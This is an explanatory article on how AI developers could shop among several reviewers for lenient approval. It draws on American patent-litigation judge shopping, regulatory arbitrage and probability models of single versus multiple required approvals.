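# Forum shopping for lenient approval in decentralized AI oversight

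## What shopping for a lenient reviewer means

Forum shopping is choosing, among several bodies with power to decide a matter, the one most likely to give a favorable decision. The term comes from litigation, but the same thing can happen wherever more than one body can grant approval. Suppose a company builds an AI system for screening job applicants and asks a regulator in one country for permission to sell it. The regulator refuses because the system rejects older applicants too often in tests. The company changes nothing, applies to the regulator in a neighboring country, and gets permission there. If that permission is valid in both countries, the first regulator's refusal has only delayed the company by a few months.

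AI developers deal with many reviewers, which here means any bodies whose approval, rating or clearance a developer needs or benefits from. A reviewer can be a unit inside the company, a government agency, a state or a private auditor. Oversight is decentralized when several reviewers can each decide on the same kind of AI system. Forum shopping is a concern when a developer can use one reviewer's approval in place of another's. If a developer needs one agency's approval on privacy and another's on safety, the agencies divide the work, but the developer can't choose between them.

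### Terms from courts, finance and corporate law

American lawyers treat forum shopping as ordinary. *Procedure, Substance, and Judge Shopping* (2026), a law review article, begins with the words "Every litigant forum shops." According to the Congressional Research Service's *Where a Suit Can Proceed* (2024), a briefing for the US Congress, a group that wants to challenge a federal law can often sue in any of several courts because the law affects people in many places. The group may choose a court based on how the local judges or juries seem likely to rule.

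Judge shopping is a narrower form of forum shopping in which a litigant seeks a particular judge. Most American federal courts assign cases by some form of lottery, which prevents judge shopping, but a few have local divisions with a single judge. From late 2018 to mid-2022, anyone who filed a patent suit in Waco, Texas, could be almost certain that Judge Alan Albright would hear it. *Do Judicial Assignments Matter?* (Ganglmair, Helmers and Love, 2024) distinguishes seeking a particular judge from seeking features of the whole venue, such as its jury pool and local procedure.

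Companies can also use regulatory arbitrage, which means arranging a business, product or location so that a lighter set of rules or a softer supervisor applies. *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits* (Pollman, 2019) gives an example of arbitrage between jurisdictions: Facebook rewrote its terms ahead of the EU's new data protection law so that its US headquarters, instead of its Irish office, would handle the data of 1.5 billion users. In arbitrage between categories, a firm stays where it is and changes its legal label, as when Uber organized its business so that its drivers would count as something other than employees. The maker of the hiring system could try the same by selling it as a scheduling tool.

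Murray (2026), in *The Offshore Origins of Regulatory Arbitrage*, finds "scant agreement" on what "regulatory arbitrage" covers and traces the term to discussions of offshore finance in the era of deregulation. For AI oversight, it helps to distinguish a change in the rules from a change in who applies them. Facebook's move changed which law applied. In forum shopping, the law may be the same everywhere while reviewers differ in leniency, the tendency to approve a case that another reviewer would refuse under the same rules. Making the rules uniform removes the incentive for arbitrage but may leave differences in leniency unchanged.

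Reviewers sometimes change their practices to attract applicants. *Forum Selling* (Klerman and Reilly, 2016) uses its title term for courts that do this to attract cases. Its main example is the Eastern District of Texas, which has no major city or technology firm. Judges there tilted their practices on case assignment, evidence-gathering, transfer and summary judgment toward patent owners, and more than a quarter of the country's patent suits in 2014 were filed there.

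Klerman and Reilly object to only some of this competition. When two companies choose a court together in a contract, both have reason to want a fair and efficient one, and New York's courts have attracted contract disputes by staffing a commercial division with expert judges. When one side chooses alone, courts compete by pleasing that side. A developer choosing a reviewer is like a patent owner choosing a court, because the people the system will screen or advise have no say in the choice.

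A developer can shop among reviewers who have no interest in its business and never change their rules, so shopping can happen without a race among reviewers. In a race to the bottom, competing jurisdictions respond to each other by weakening their rules to attract or keep firms. In the late nineteenth century, New Jersey loosened its corporation law and collected fees from companies that did their business elsewhere. New York, losing incorporations, relaxed its own law in 1890 and again in 1892. Also in 1892, its governor approved a special charter for General Electric on the New Jersey model, reasoning that the company would otherwise go to New Jersey. In 1933, Justice Louis Brandeis of the US Supreme Court called the race one "not of diligence but of laxity." Klerman and Reilly note that some corporate law scholars see a race to the top instead, because managers gain from incorporating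 where the law makes their firm worth more.

### The levels of AI review

Inside a company, the safety, security and legal teams may each have the power to clear a release or an experiment, and the staff who want the clearance may decide which team to ask. Among government agencies, the choice tends to depend on the use that the developer declares, since a health regulator, a financial regulator and a data protection authority may all have a claim to review the same general-purpose model. Among states and countries, the developer can choose where to establish itself, where to test and where to launch first. The developer has the widest choice among private auditors, because it hires them.

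Writers on AI policy have worried mostly about forum shopping between countries. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early proposal for regulating the most capable models, lists among its open questions how to avoid "regulatory flight" to places with less onerous rules. The *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) includes regulatory arbitrage among the cross-border problems that countries find harder to address without strong coordination. It adds that coordination limits sovereignty and regulatory experimentation and requires drawn-out negotiation. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, expects governments and companies to trade off the risk of arbitrage against the risk of fragmentation into a patchwork of national regimes.

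*Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) comes closest to describing developers choosing a reviewer. In a regulatory sandbox, a regulator supervises the testing of a new product, sometimes under relaxed rules. The article predicts "sandbox arbitrage", in which some developers will apply to whichever country's sandbox they think is less strict. Like the other warnings, this prediction is based on incentives and on what firms have done in other fields.

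### Approval and disclosure

A developer can shop for leniency only when a reviewer can decide for or against it. Approval requirements involve such a decision, and the system stays off the market until it is approved. A disclosure duty only requires the developer to publish or file something, such as a safety protocol, test results or an incident report. The agency that receives the filing may punish the developer if it is missing or false, but the agency doesn't grant permission, so the developer has no approval to seek from a more lenient one.

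Much recent AI policy is of this second sort. Bengio and colleagues report that China, the EU and the United States, among others, have called for and begun to put in place safety evaluations, transparency disclosures, whistleblower protections and incident reporting. They also report that there is no established way to validate, before release, a developer's own decision that a risk is acceptable. If they are right, the developer of a general-purpose model in early 2026 usually faced no outside body that could turn it down, so there was no equivalent of the refusal in the hiring example.

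Disclosure rules still leave room for forum shopping. If a rule binds only firms in a certain place, a firm has a reason to move elsewhere, a practice called regulatory arbitrage. If a rule requires a developer to publish an outside auditor's findings, the developer still picks the auditor. Company sign-offs and parts of the EU's AI Act also still require approval, not just disclosure. Under the Act, some products need an assessment by a notified body, a private or public organization that an EU country designates to assess products before sale.

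### The argument in six premises

The claim that decentralized oversight lets developers obtain approvals they should not get depends on six premises. Whether each premise holds may vary by setting.

1. The developer can choose its reviewer. A rule that fixes the reviewer by place, by product or by chance would count against this. Gugliuzza and Anderson (2025), in *Why Do Judges Compete for Cases?*, make the point for courts: whatever else a judge offers, plaintiffs must be able to know before they file that the case will go to that judge. Random assignment, which allocates each case by chance, takes that knowledge away.

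2. Reviewers differ in leniency. The best evidence against this would be several reviewers reaching the same decision on the same file. Unequal approval rates prove little in either direction, because a reviewer who approves nearly everything may be receiving the safer systems.

3. The developer can tell which reviewer is lenient. This fails where reviewers have short records, keep their decisions secret or decide erratically. A developer that is free to reapply after a refusal can manage without the knowledge, though, by trying one reviewer after another until somebody errs in its favor.

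4. One approval is enough. A duty to win every reviewer's consent would count against this, and so would a rule that one reviewer's refusal binds the rest. Mutual recognition, a rule by which the other reviewers accept an approval that one of them has given, counts for it. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* points to a provision of this type: the European Commission may set guidelines so that participation in one country's sandbox has the same legal effects across the Union.

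5. The gain exceeds the cost of choosing. Pollman asks why firms do not engage in more arbitrage than they do, and finds part of the answer in bundling. A company that moves for the sake of one mild rule takes on the rest of that place's law too, and may give up investors, skilled workers or the value of its brand. Conspicuous avoidance can also cost it public goodwill. Sometimes the approval itself loses its worth: when Arizona and South Dakota offered corporate charters at bargain prices, they attracted so many dubious companies that investors grew wary of corporations from either state.

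6. The approvals obtained this way are worse. Against this would count a finding that systems from lenient reviewers do no more harm than others, or that the strict reviewers had been refusing safe systems. Klerman and Reilly consider the parallel defense of forum shopping in court, that judges who favor plaintiffs might offset a general bias toward defendants. They reject it for patents, where most commentators already thought the law too generous to patent owners.

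The list omits competition among reviewers because the argument doesn't depend on it. Where reviewers do compete, the problem gets worse over time, since a reviewer that wants applicants has a reason to become more lenient. The motive need not be money. American federal trial judges have fixed salaries and life tenure, but Gugliuzza and Anderson still find reasons for them to seek cases, including intellectual interest, fame, business for the local economy, and a better-paid career after leaving the bench. A private auditor that depends on fees has a more obvious motive.

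### Harmless reasons for choosing a reviewer

A developer may prefer a reviewer for reasons other than leniency. The reviewer may understand the technology, decide in weeks where others take a year, or have its office in the city where the developer's engineers work. The Congressional Research Service reports that some commentators defend forum shopping in court in a similar way, saying that no clear line separates accepted litigation strategy from the practices that cause concern.

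Patent owners' reasons for choosing Judge Albright's court in Waco are hard to separate. He had spent nearly two decades as an intellectual property litigator, and his default schedule aimed at a trial within about 18 months, so a patent owner could say that it went there for expertise and speed. But the speed also affected the result. The US patent office has a board that can reconsider whether a patent is valid. Its reviews also take about 18 months, and it has commonly declined to open one when a trial would come first. A fast court could therefore shield a weak patent from a second reviewer. *Procedure, Substance, and Judge Shopping* finds that favorable procedure also attracts litigants in several other areas of law, as do a judge's known views.

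Records of who applied where are not enough to separate these motives. Ganglmair and colleagues attribute this problem to selection bias. When litigants choose a judge because they expect to do well, the results in that court reflect that choice as well as the judge. Suppose that one AI reviewer approves 90 percent of applications and another approves 60 percent. The first may be lenient. It may instead attract careful developers because it is quick, in which case it may be no more lenient than the second. It may also attract developers with weak systems, in which case it is more lenient than the approval rates suggest.

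Ganglmair and colleagues could avoid the problem because the Waco court's district changed its rule in July 2022 to spread new patent cases roughly at random among twelve judges. Among the cases assigned this way, those before Albright had earlier trial dates and were less likely to raise a common defense, that the invention is not the kind of thing a patent can cover. Because Albright offered both speed and favorable handling, we can't tell from this comparison which one a given plaintiff wanted.

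The order of events can reveal more about a developer's motives than approval rates do. A developer that starts with a quick reviewer may have wanted speed. But if another reviewer refused the system a week earlier and the developer hasn't changed it since, it wanted a different answer, though it may believe, sometimes rightly, that the first answer was wrong.

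## How the number of reviewers changes what gets approved

A developer that takes a refused system to a second reviewer may win approval even if the two reviewers are equally strict. Every reviewer makes mistakes, and a second application gives the developer another chance to benefit from one. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) studies how individual decision makers' errors add up under different arrangements. In a polyarchy, any unit can approve a project alone, and a project that one unit rejects can go to another. In a hierarchy, a project has to pass every unit in turn. The polyarchy accepts more good projects and more bad ones. Decentralized oversight resembles a polyarchy when one approval is enough, but it resembles a hierarchy when the developer needs every reviewer's consent.

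### One approval or all of them

Suppose each of n reviewers independently approves a certain kind of system with probability p. If all of them have to approve, the system passes with probability pⁿ. If one approval is enough, the system fails only when every reviewer refuses, so it passes with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With two or more reviewers, the second probability is higher for safe and unsafe systems alike, unless p is 0 or 1.

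Both formulas assume that reviewers err independently. This means that an unsafe system that fooled the first reviewer is no more likely than any other unsafe system to fool the second.

In this example, 200 of 1,000 applications are for unsafe systems, and each reviewer approves 90 percent of safe systems and 10 percent of unsafe ones. The table also includes a middle rule, two approvals out of three, which belongs to a family of committee rules in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988).

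| Rule | Safe systems approved (of 800) | Unsafe systems approved (of 200) | Unsafe share of approved systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 720 | 20 | 2.7% |
| Any one of three | 799 | 54 | 6.4% |
| Two of three | 778 | 6 | 0.7% |
| All three | 583 | 0.2 | 0.03% |

When approval from any one of three reviewers is enough, 27 percent of unsafe systems pass. When all three must approve, only 0.1 percent of unsafe systems pass, but 27 percent of safe systems fail.

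The second reviewer approves another 72 safe systems and 18 unsafe ones. The third approves 7 more safe systems and 16 more unsafe ones, because 162 of the 170 systems left after two refusals are unsafe. A system approved on its first application has a 2.7 percent chance of being unsafe, compared with 69 percent for one approved on its third. A customer who sees only the approval can't tell how many applications it took.

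The any-one rule lets through 216 more safe systems than the all-three rule, but also 54 more unsafe ones, a ratio of four to one. Requiring all three approvals is therefore better if an unsafe system does more than four times as much harm as a safe one does good. Sah and Stiglitz make the same point by noting that the two arrangements treat a project differently only when the reviewers disagree about it, so the better choice depends on whether projects with mixed reviews are worth having.

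Here the two-of-three rule beats a single reviewer on both counts, but it requires 3,000 reviews instead of 1,000 if all three reviewers examine everything. The any-one rule needs about 1,430, since most developers stop after their first approval. The effort that reviews require is central to the 1988 article, since without it an organization could add reviewers until its errors disappeared.

### Choosing a reviewer and trying again

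So far the reviewers have been equally strict. In the next example, they approve 5, 10 and 30 percent of unsafe systems respectively. The table shows the chance that an unsafe system is approved, depending on whether the developer can choose its reviewer and whether it can reapply after a refusal.

| | One application only | Reapplies until approved or refused by all three |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer assigned by chance | 15% | 40% |
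| Developer chooses the reviewer | 30% | 40% |

Choosing the most lenient reviewer raises the figure from 15 to 30 percent, and reapplying after a refusal raises it further, to 40 percent.

Random assignment prevents a developer from choosing its reviewer, but it doesn't lower the approval rate here if the developer can reapply until it has tried everyone. A ban on reapplying, on its own, still lets the developer choose the reviewer that approves 30 percent. A regulator would need both measures to get the rate down to 15 percent. Developers can still gain from reapplying when reviewers are equally strict. In the first table, three reviewers who each approve 10 percent of unsafe systems together approve 27 percent.

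Knowing which reviewer is most lenient helps a developer shopping for approval very little. With an unsafe system, it applies about 2.3 times on average if it starts with the most lenient reviewer, and about 2.6 times if it approaches reviewers in random order.

An appeal against a refusal also adds a chance of approval. All these figures assume that the developer submits the same system each time. If the developer fixes the fault that led to the refusal, the next reviewer judges a different and probably safer system, which a flat ban on reapplying would also block.

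### When the developer stops

Few developers would try every reviewer regardless of the cost. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from drug approval. A company can pay $10 million for a clinical trial that has a 5 percent chance of getting an ineffective drug approved. If approval is worth $100 million, the company can expect $5 million back, so it doesn't run a trial for a drug it knows is ineffective. If approval is worth $1 billion, it can expect $50 million back, so the trial is profitable. With 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, and a trial that passes 80 percent of effective drugs, 56 percent of the approved drugs would then be ineffective. Cutting the chance of a wrong approval to 0.5 percent would reduce the expected return to $5 million, less than the trial costs.

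The developer reasons the same way after a refusal. It can't recover what it has already spent, so it applies again as long as the chance of approval, multiplied by the value of approval, exceeds the cost of the next application.

Suppose an application costs $1 million, approval is worth $15 million, and the developer knows its system is unsafe. The developer applies first to the most lenient reviewer, where a 30 percent chance of approval is worth $4.5 million. If rejected, it applies to the next reviewer, where a 10 percent chance is worth $1.5 million. It doesn't apply to the strictest reviewer, because a 5 percent chance is worth only $750,000, less than the cost of applying. Its overall chance of approval from the first two reviewers is 37 percent.

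A developer that isn't sure whether its system is safe learns from each refusal. If it faces the three equally strict reviewers of the first example and knows only that 20 percent of systems are unsafe, its chance of approval is 74 percent with the first reviewer, 35 percent with the second after one refusal, and 14 percent with the third after two. It would apply to the third reviewer only if approval were worth more than about seven times the cost of applying.

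Higher filing costs discourage repeat applications. At $2 million an application, the developer with the unsafe system stops after the first refusal, and above $4.5 million it never applies. A developer with a safe system of the same value would still apply, because a 90 percent chance of approval is worth $13.5 million. But a small firm whose safe system is worth only $3 million would not. Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025), in *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, count it as an error of the approval process when such firms don't apply, and give the example of drugs for rare diseases, where revenue is low relative to the cost of trials. They also prove that, for a given standard of evidence, developers below a certain level of quality don't apply, and that this level falls as the standard loosens. A lenient reviewer therefore attracts weaker applications as well as approving more of them.

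Charging developers to reapply would target those with unsafe systems better than raising the fee for everyone. In the first example, 10 percent of developers with safe systems would need to apply a second time, compared with 90 percent of those with unsafe ones. Delay works like a fee, since the developer can lose months of sales with each further review.

### Reviewers who make the same mistakes

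Real reviewers may use the same tests, hire people with the same training and miss the same faults. Suppose that 5 percent of unsafe systems have a flaw that none of the three reviewers can detect. The reviewers err independently on the rest, and each still approves 10 percent of unsafe systems overall. A developer that tries all three then gets an unsafe system through 19 percent of the time, down from 27 percent. If all three have to approve, the figure rises from 0.1 percent to 5 percent. Shared mistakes make trying several reviewers less rewarding, but they weaken the protection of requiring several approvals much more.

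Researchers have measured how often AI models that grade answers or compare other models' output make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families how two statements relate, such as whether one follows from the other. The majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer. Kohli estimated how many independent judges the panel was equivalent to by dividing the number of judges, n, by 1 + (n − 1)r, where r is the average correlation between their errors. On the main set of questions, r was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When all nine agreed, they were right 91 percent of the time.

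More accurate judges can share even more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested three leading models from different companies, each 91 to 93 percent accurate at picking the better of two responses. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three models were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Six leading models were equivalent to 1.9, and adding five weaker models with publicly available weights raised that to 3.8.

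None of these models was deciding whether to approve an AI system. The effective number of judges also can't simply replace n in the approval formulas, because it measures how much independent information the votes contain, not the chance that an unsafe system is approved. Still, the results give reason to doubt that three reviewers provide three independent checks if all of them rely on AI models for testing. They also suggest that a refused developer would do best to go next to a reviewer with different methods, whose mistakes are less likely to match the first one's.

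### Knowing about earlier refusals

If refusals are secret, a reviewer can't tell a new application from one that others have turned down. In the first example, where developers apply to the three reviewers in random order until one approves, 38 percent of the applications a reviewer receives are for unsafe systems, even though only 20 percent of the systems are unsafe. Sah and Stiglitz show that decision makers who understand this will set a stricter standard than they would in a hierarchy. Once they do, the polyarchy may no longer accept more good projects than the hierarchy. The stricter standard also applies to developers applying for the first time.

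That result depends on the reviewer's incentives. The units in the model are firms, which lose money on the bad projects they accept. A reviewer that bears none of the harm from a wrong approval has less reason to tighten its standard.

Sah and Stiglitz also consider an arrangement in which firms label the projects they reject, at some cost, so that other firms can apply a different standard to those projects alone. A different standard makes sense because when one reviewer has refused a system and an equally reliable one has approved it, the two decisions cancel out, and the chance that the system is unsafe is back at 20 percent, as if nobody had examined it. A second reviewer that knew of the refusal would therefore need stronger evidence than its usual test provides to justify approval. It might be able to get that evidence if it learned the reasons for the refusal and could test for that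 fault.

Disclosing rejections can have side effects when some approvals carry more prestige than others. In *Fear of Rejection?* (2013), Farhi, Lerner and Tirole model sellers who can apply to a demanding certifier first and, if it secretly rejects them, move on to an easier one, as academic authors do with journals. Buyers then suspect that a product with the lesser certificate was rejected elsewhere, which gives other sellers more reason to try the demanding certifier first. Compulsory disclosure of rejections makes sellers better off as a group but leaves buyers less informed about quality, and buyers may gain or lose overall.

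This is a weaker argument against disclosure in AI oversight than it may seem. In the model, two certifiers applying the same standard always reach the same answer, so no seller can get a bad product through by luck. The model therefore excludes the situation in the first example, where a developer keeps applying until an equally strict reviewer makes a mistake.

### Why some developers want a strict reviewer

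A developer may also need an approval that other people find convincing. *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) analyzes how the owner of an idea chooses a certifier when the owner has to win over users. A certifier that gives less weight to the owner's interests is less likely to endorse the idea, but its endorsement makes users more willing to adopt the idea or pay for it. The owner of an attractive idea can go to a friendly certifier because users need little persuading, while the owner of a weaker idea has to choose a more credible certifier and offer users more concessions, such as a promise to license patents free of charge.

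A developer that customers trust less may have to choose a stricter reviewer. Suppose the three reviewers who approve 5, 10 and 30 percent of unsafe systems each approve 90 percent of safe ones, and customers will buy an approved system only if they think the chance that it is unsafe is below 10 percent. Customers believe that 20 percent of an established developer's systems are unsafe. Approval by the most lenient reviewer lowers their estimate to 7.7 percent, so the developer can use that reviewer. For an unknown developer, customers start at 60 percent. Approval by the most lenient reviewer lowers their estimate only to 33 percent, and approval by the middle one to 14 percent, so this developer needs the strictest reviewer, whose approval lowers it to 7.7 percent.

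*The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations* (Chiao, Lerner and Tirole, 2005) tested an earlier version of the theory on nearly 60 bodies that set technical standards, mostly in computing, telecommunications and electronics. The study scored each body on how far its structure favored the companies proposing standards and on how many concessions it required from them. Bodies that favored proposers more tended to require fewer concessions (a correlation of −0.53). They also tended to work in more mature fields, where the researchers expected proposals to be more attractive. The link between favoring proposers and requiring fewer concessions was weaker where a body had few rivals, as an extension of the theory had predicted. However, the study compared the bodies' rules and did not follow individual proposals to see which companies went where, or whether any had first been refused.

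In this theory, a weakness pushes an owner toward a tough certifier only if users can already see it, so a developer that alone knows of a fault has no such reason to seek a tougher test. Users also have to know how strict each certifier is and be free to turn the product down. If customers ask only whether a system is legal to sell, approval from the most lenient reviewer is worth as much to the developer as any other. With a hiring system, job applicants' doubts about a lenient reviewer don't lose the developer a sale, because the employer is the customer.

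## Choosing the judge in American courts

A choice of reviewer matters only if applicants use it. American patent litigation is a good place to check whether they do, because the same federal patent law applies in all 94 trial court districts. A patent owner who prefers one district to another is mostly choosing who will apply that law and by what procedure. Court filings are also public, and patent owners in one district lost the ability to choose their judge on a known date, so filings before and after can be compared.

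### One judge in Waco

The Senate confirmed Alan Albright as a judge of the Western District of Texas in September 2018. He lived in Austin but put his chambers 100 miles north, in Waco, where the courthouse had no judge. The district covers more than 50 counties in seven divisions. As the only judge in the Waco division, Albright received every civil case filed there. The rules on where a patent owner may sue apply to the district as a whole, so an owner could sue a company in Waco because the company had an office in Austin.

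Ganglmair and colleagues count three patent suits a quarter in Waco in the year before Judge Albright arrived. Over the next three years the district received about 140 a quarter, and nearly all of them went to him. His court received more than 20 percent of the country's patent suits in 2020 and 25 percent in 2021. He had invited patent suits in press interviews, speeches and conference appearances. Some of these suits would otherwise have gone to other courts, but earlier research by Helmers and Love suggests that patent owners would not have filed hundreds of the others at all.

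Patent owners liked Albright's fast schedule, which could keep the patent office from reconsidering a weak patent. Lawyers also believed that he seldom paused a suit to wait for the patent office and was reluctant to throw out patents on things that the law doesn't allow anyone to patent. They expected him to refuse transfers to courts nearer the evidence, and the appeals court forcefully reversed several of his refusals. An accused company with a good defense might therefore have to pay for most of a lawsuit before that defense helped, and settling was often cheaper. Gugliuzza and Anderson think this pressure to settle mostly explains why patent owners chose Albright. More than 80 percent of the patent suits filed in 2010 and 2012 ended in settlement, so owners care more about bargaining power than about the verdict.

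In November 2021, leading members of a Senate subcommittee complained to Chief Justice John Roberts about an "extreme concentration" of patent cases in the district. On July 25, 2022, the district's chief judge, Orlando Garcia, ordered that new Waco patent cases go at random to one of twelve judges, including Albright. Garcia's successor kept the rule.

### What random assignment changed

Ganglmair and colleagues compared monthly patent filings in the Western District with those in other district courts from July 2017 to October 2023, which controls for nationwide changes in patent litigation. As a second check, they combined the ten next most popular patent courts into an artificial comparison court. Its filings tracked the Western District's reasonably well before the order and stayed roughly level afterward, while the Western District's fell immediately.

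Before the order, an owner with a wholly new case could be certain of getting Albright. Afterward the chance was about 11 percent. New filings fell by an estimated 71 percent, from 76 to 22 a month. The law and the district had not changed, so the loss of a guaranteed judge seems the best explanation.

The 71 percent figure overstates the drop in total filings, though. The researchers excluded "related" suits, in which an owner sues again over a patent already before a judge, from their count after the order, but their earlier baseline of 76 a month appears to include them. The law firm Goodwin counted all patent suits in Waco and found 540 in the seven months from August 2021 and 403 in the same months a year later, a drop of 25 percent. By early 2023 the total had fallen to about 40 a month, roughly half the earlier average.

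Another reason Albright kept so many cases is that the court sends related suits to the judge who has the earlier case, a practice that RPX's *Judge Albright Still Gets Most West Texas Patent Cases* (2023) describes as "grandfathering". According to the legal data company Lex Machina, he received 512 of the district's 537 patent cases in 2022 before the order and 165 of 330 in the rest of the year. Among patent owners who file many suits, his share after the order was 67 percent. One of them, Cedar Lane Technologies, filed 18 suits in October 2022, and all went to Albright because he was already hearing related ones.

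If he received every related suit and 11 percent of the rest, about 44 percent of suits must have been related. Goodwin doubted that related suits accounted for the judge's whole share, but in March 2023 the judge received only 5 of 37 suits. In 2024 a new order required owners to justify any claim that a suit was related, according to Patent Progress (2024), a website that favors random assignment everywhere. An AI rule that sent each new version of a system back to the reviewer that cleared the first one would similarly let developers keep a reviewer they had already chosen.

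Most owners who had filed in Waco before the order filed no new cases there afterward. The researchers' model suggests that the first to leave should have been owners whose patents are valuable but might not survive a challenge, because an increased risk of losing the patent matters most to them. An owner who loses at trial may lose the patent as well, and the model assumes that this is less likely in front of Albright. In the researchers' worked example, the risk is 12.5 percent with him and 25 percent elsewhere, so an owner with a one-in-ten chance of getting him faces a risk of nearly 24 percent.

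The data give this prediction some support. The patents in later suits belonged to smaller families of related patents (5.3 on average, down from 7.5), which the researchers take as a sign of lower value. Three other measures suggested that these patents were also less open to challenge, but several more showed no clear difference. If the prediction is right, the guarantee of a favorable judge had attracted weak cases, as a lenient reviewer attracts weak applications.

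The evidence on how Albright treated his cases is more limited. His trial dates were 162 days earlier on average, but only 15 randomly assigned cases had a trial date. The rate at which defendants argued that a patent covered something unpatentable differed by 2.4 percentage points, based on 198 cases. The researchers found no clear difference in settlement rates. Two of the three researchers had financial support from the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group.

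### Judges who want more cases

Waco was the second small Texas city to become a center of patent litigation, after Marshall, a city of 23,000 in the Eastern District. In 2015 that district received more than 2,500 patent suits, nearly half the national total, and most of them went to one judge in Marshall, Rodney Gilstrap. Gugliuzza and Anderson attribute this to a fifteen-year campaign by the court's judges. For much of the following decade, the court's assignment rules gave Gilstrap every patent case filed in Marshall.

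Forum selling, as Klerman and Reilly describe it, can happen even if most judges don't want extra work. It takes only a few who do, because plaintiffs can all go to the same court. The average strictness of the country's judges is then a poor guide to how a typical case is treated.

Klerman and Reilly also explain why appeals don't stop judges from favoring plaintiffs. Trial judges have wide discretion over schedules, the exchange of evidence and transfers, and higher courts are reluctant to interfere with these decisions. A judge can therefore favor plaintiffs through procedure without misstating patent law. An AI reviewer could do something similar by asking for less evidence or setting a shorter testing period, and another body that checked only its final decisions might not notice.

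The motives of the Eastern District's judges are harder to establish than their practices. Klerman and Reilly suspect the judges wanted prestige and local business, but a judge might also adopt a fast schedule because he thinks litigation is too slow. Win rates don't settle the question. Gugliuzza and Anderson cite a study of suits filed in 2008 and 2009 in which patent owners won 45 percent of the time in the Eastern District and 26 percent of the time nationally. But the owners had chosen that court, so they may have brought different cases there.

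The same incentive exists outside the courts. A trademark owner who claims someone else's internet domain name can take the dispute to private arbitration, and the trademark owner alone chooses the provider. Klerman and Reilly doubt that this produces unbiased decisions, even though every domain name holder has formally agreed to the system.

### The 2017 venue ruling and the return to East Texas

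Until 2017, a patent owner could sue most companies in almost any district where they sold the product in question. The Supreme Court narrowed the choice that year in *TC Heartland v. Kraft Foods*. An owner now has to sue an American company either in the state where it is incorporated or in a district where it is accused of infringing the patent and has a regular place of business.

The Eastern District's share of patent suits fell from more than 40 percent to about 10 percent within a few years, according to Finnegan's *East Texas Reclaims Its Patent Crown* (2026). Managing IP's *Half-year data reveals how far Eastern District of Texas has fallen* (2018) put the share at 11.8 percent in the first half of 2018, compared with 19.9 percent for Delaware. Many American companies are incorporated in Delaware, so they could still be sued there after the ruling.

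The ruling limited which districts a patent owner could choose but left each district free to assign cases as it liked. Albright took his seat the next year, in a district that includes Austin, where many technology companies have offices. By 2021 his court had about a quarter of the country's patent suits. The ruling had broken up one concentration of suits, but another had formed where owners could still pick their judge.

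The table shows what happened after random assignment ended that guarantee in Waco. The figures for the two earlier periods come from Goodwin, and those for 2026 come from Unified Patents, which campaigns for disclosure of who pays for patent suits.

| Patent suits per month (share of US total) | Eastern District of Texas | Western District of Texas | Delaware |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 to March 2022 | 34 (11%) | 79 (25%) | 71 (22%) |
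| August 2022 to March 2023 | 38 (13%) | 55 (19%) | 46 (16%) |
| July to September 2026 | 133 (34%) | 25 (7%) | 52 (13%) |

In the first months after the order, the Western District lost 24 suits a month and the Eastern District gained four. Ganglmair and colleagues found no clear sign of a move to East Texas through October 2023 and concluded that most of the missing suits had never been filed. But the Eastern District's caseload then grew quickly. Finnegan, a law firm, cites a Lex Machina count of 1,245 patent suits there in 2025, nearly double the number in 2023 and more than the Western District and Delaware combined. In the third quarter of 2026, the Eastern District received 400 of the country's 1,166 patent suits, including more than half of those brought by firms that make their money by enforcing patents.

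Bloomberg Law's *Patent Cases Clog Texas Federal Court as Certainty Search Shifts* (2026) attributes the growth to patent owners who left the Western District when it began to spread out its cases. That probably explains part of the growth, but other things also changed. In April 2022 a Delaware judge began requiring parties to disclose outside funding. Delaware's share of patent suits fell from 22.2 percent in 2017–2020 to 11.1 percent in 2025, so some owners may have been avoiding disclosure. In 2025 the patent office also began turning away most requests to reconsider patents, which makes a weak patent more useful in any court. National totals can't show whether the owners who left Waco are the ones now filing in Marshall.

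Random assignment in one court clearly reduced shopping for one judge. It may have reduced judge shopping nationally for a year or two, but the evidence for a lasting national reduction is weak.

### Lawsuits against federal policy

Unlike patent owners, who mostly want a settlement, opponents of a federal policy want a ruling that blocks it. Some have looked for court divisions with one or very few judges whose views they know. In 2019 Matthew Kacsmaryk became the only judge in the Amarillo division of the Northern District of Texas. Ganglmair and colleagues list orders with nationwide effect that activist litigators then won from him, including one suspending approval of the abortion drug mifepristone. Litigants took other national disputes to judges in Lubbock, Texas, and Monroe, Louisiana, who received the great majority of civil cases in their divisions.

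The American Bar Association (ABA, 2023) cites a review of 19 suits that Texas filed against federal laws or policies in 2021 and 2022. Eighteen went to judges appointed by a president of the party opposed to the administration. Seven of those 18 were in single-judge divisions and eight in two-judge divisions. According to Law & Crime, the Justice Department later told a court that Texas had filed 28 suits against the federal government in the state's federal courts, all in just seven divisions. As the defendant, the department had an interest in making the pattern look bad, but anyone can check where the suits were filed.

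In March 2024 the Judicial Conference, which makes policy for the federal courts, tried to end judge shopping. Under its policy, a court should assign a suit that seeks to block or compel a state or federal action to a judge drawn from the whole district. ABA Journal's *U.S. courts clarify policy limiting 'judge shopping'* reported that the policy excludes criminal and bankruptcy cases. The policy is also only advisory, because federal law lets each district court decide how to divide its work.

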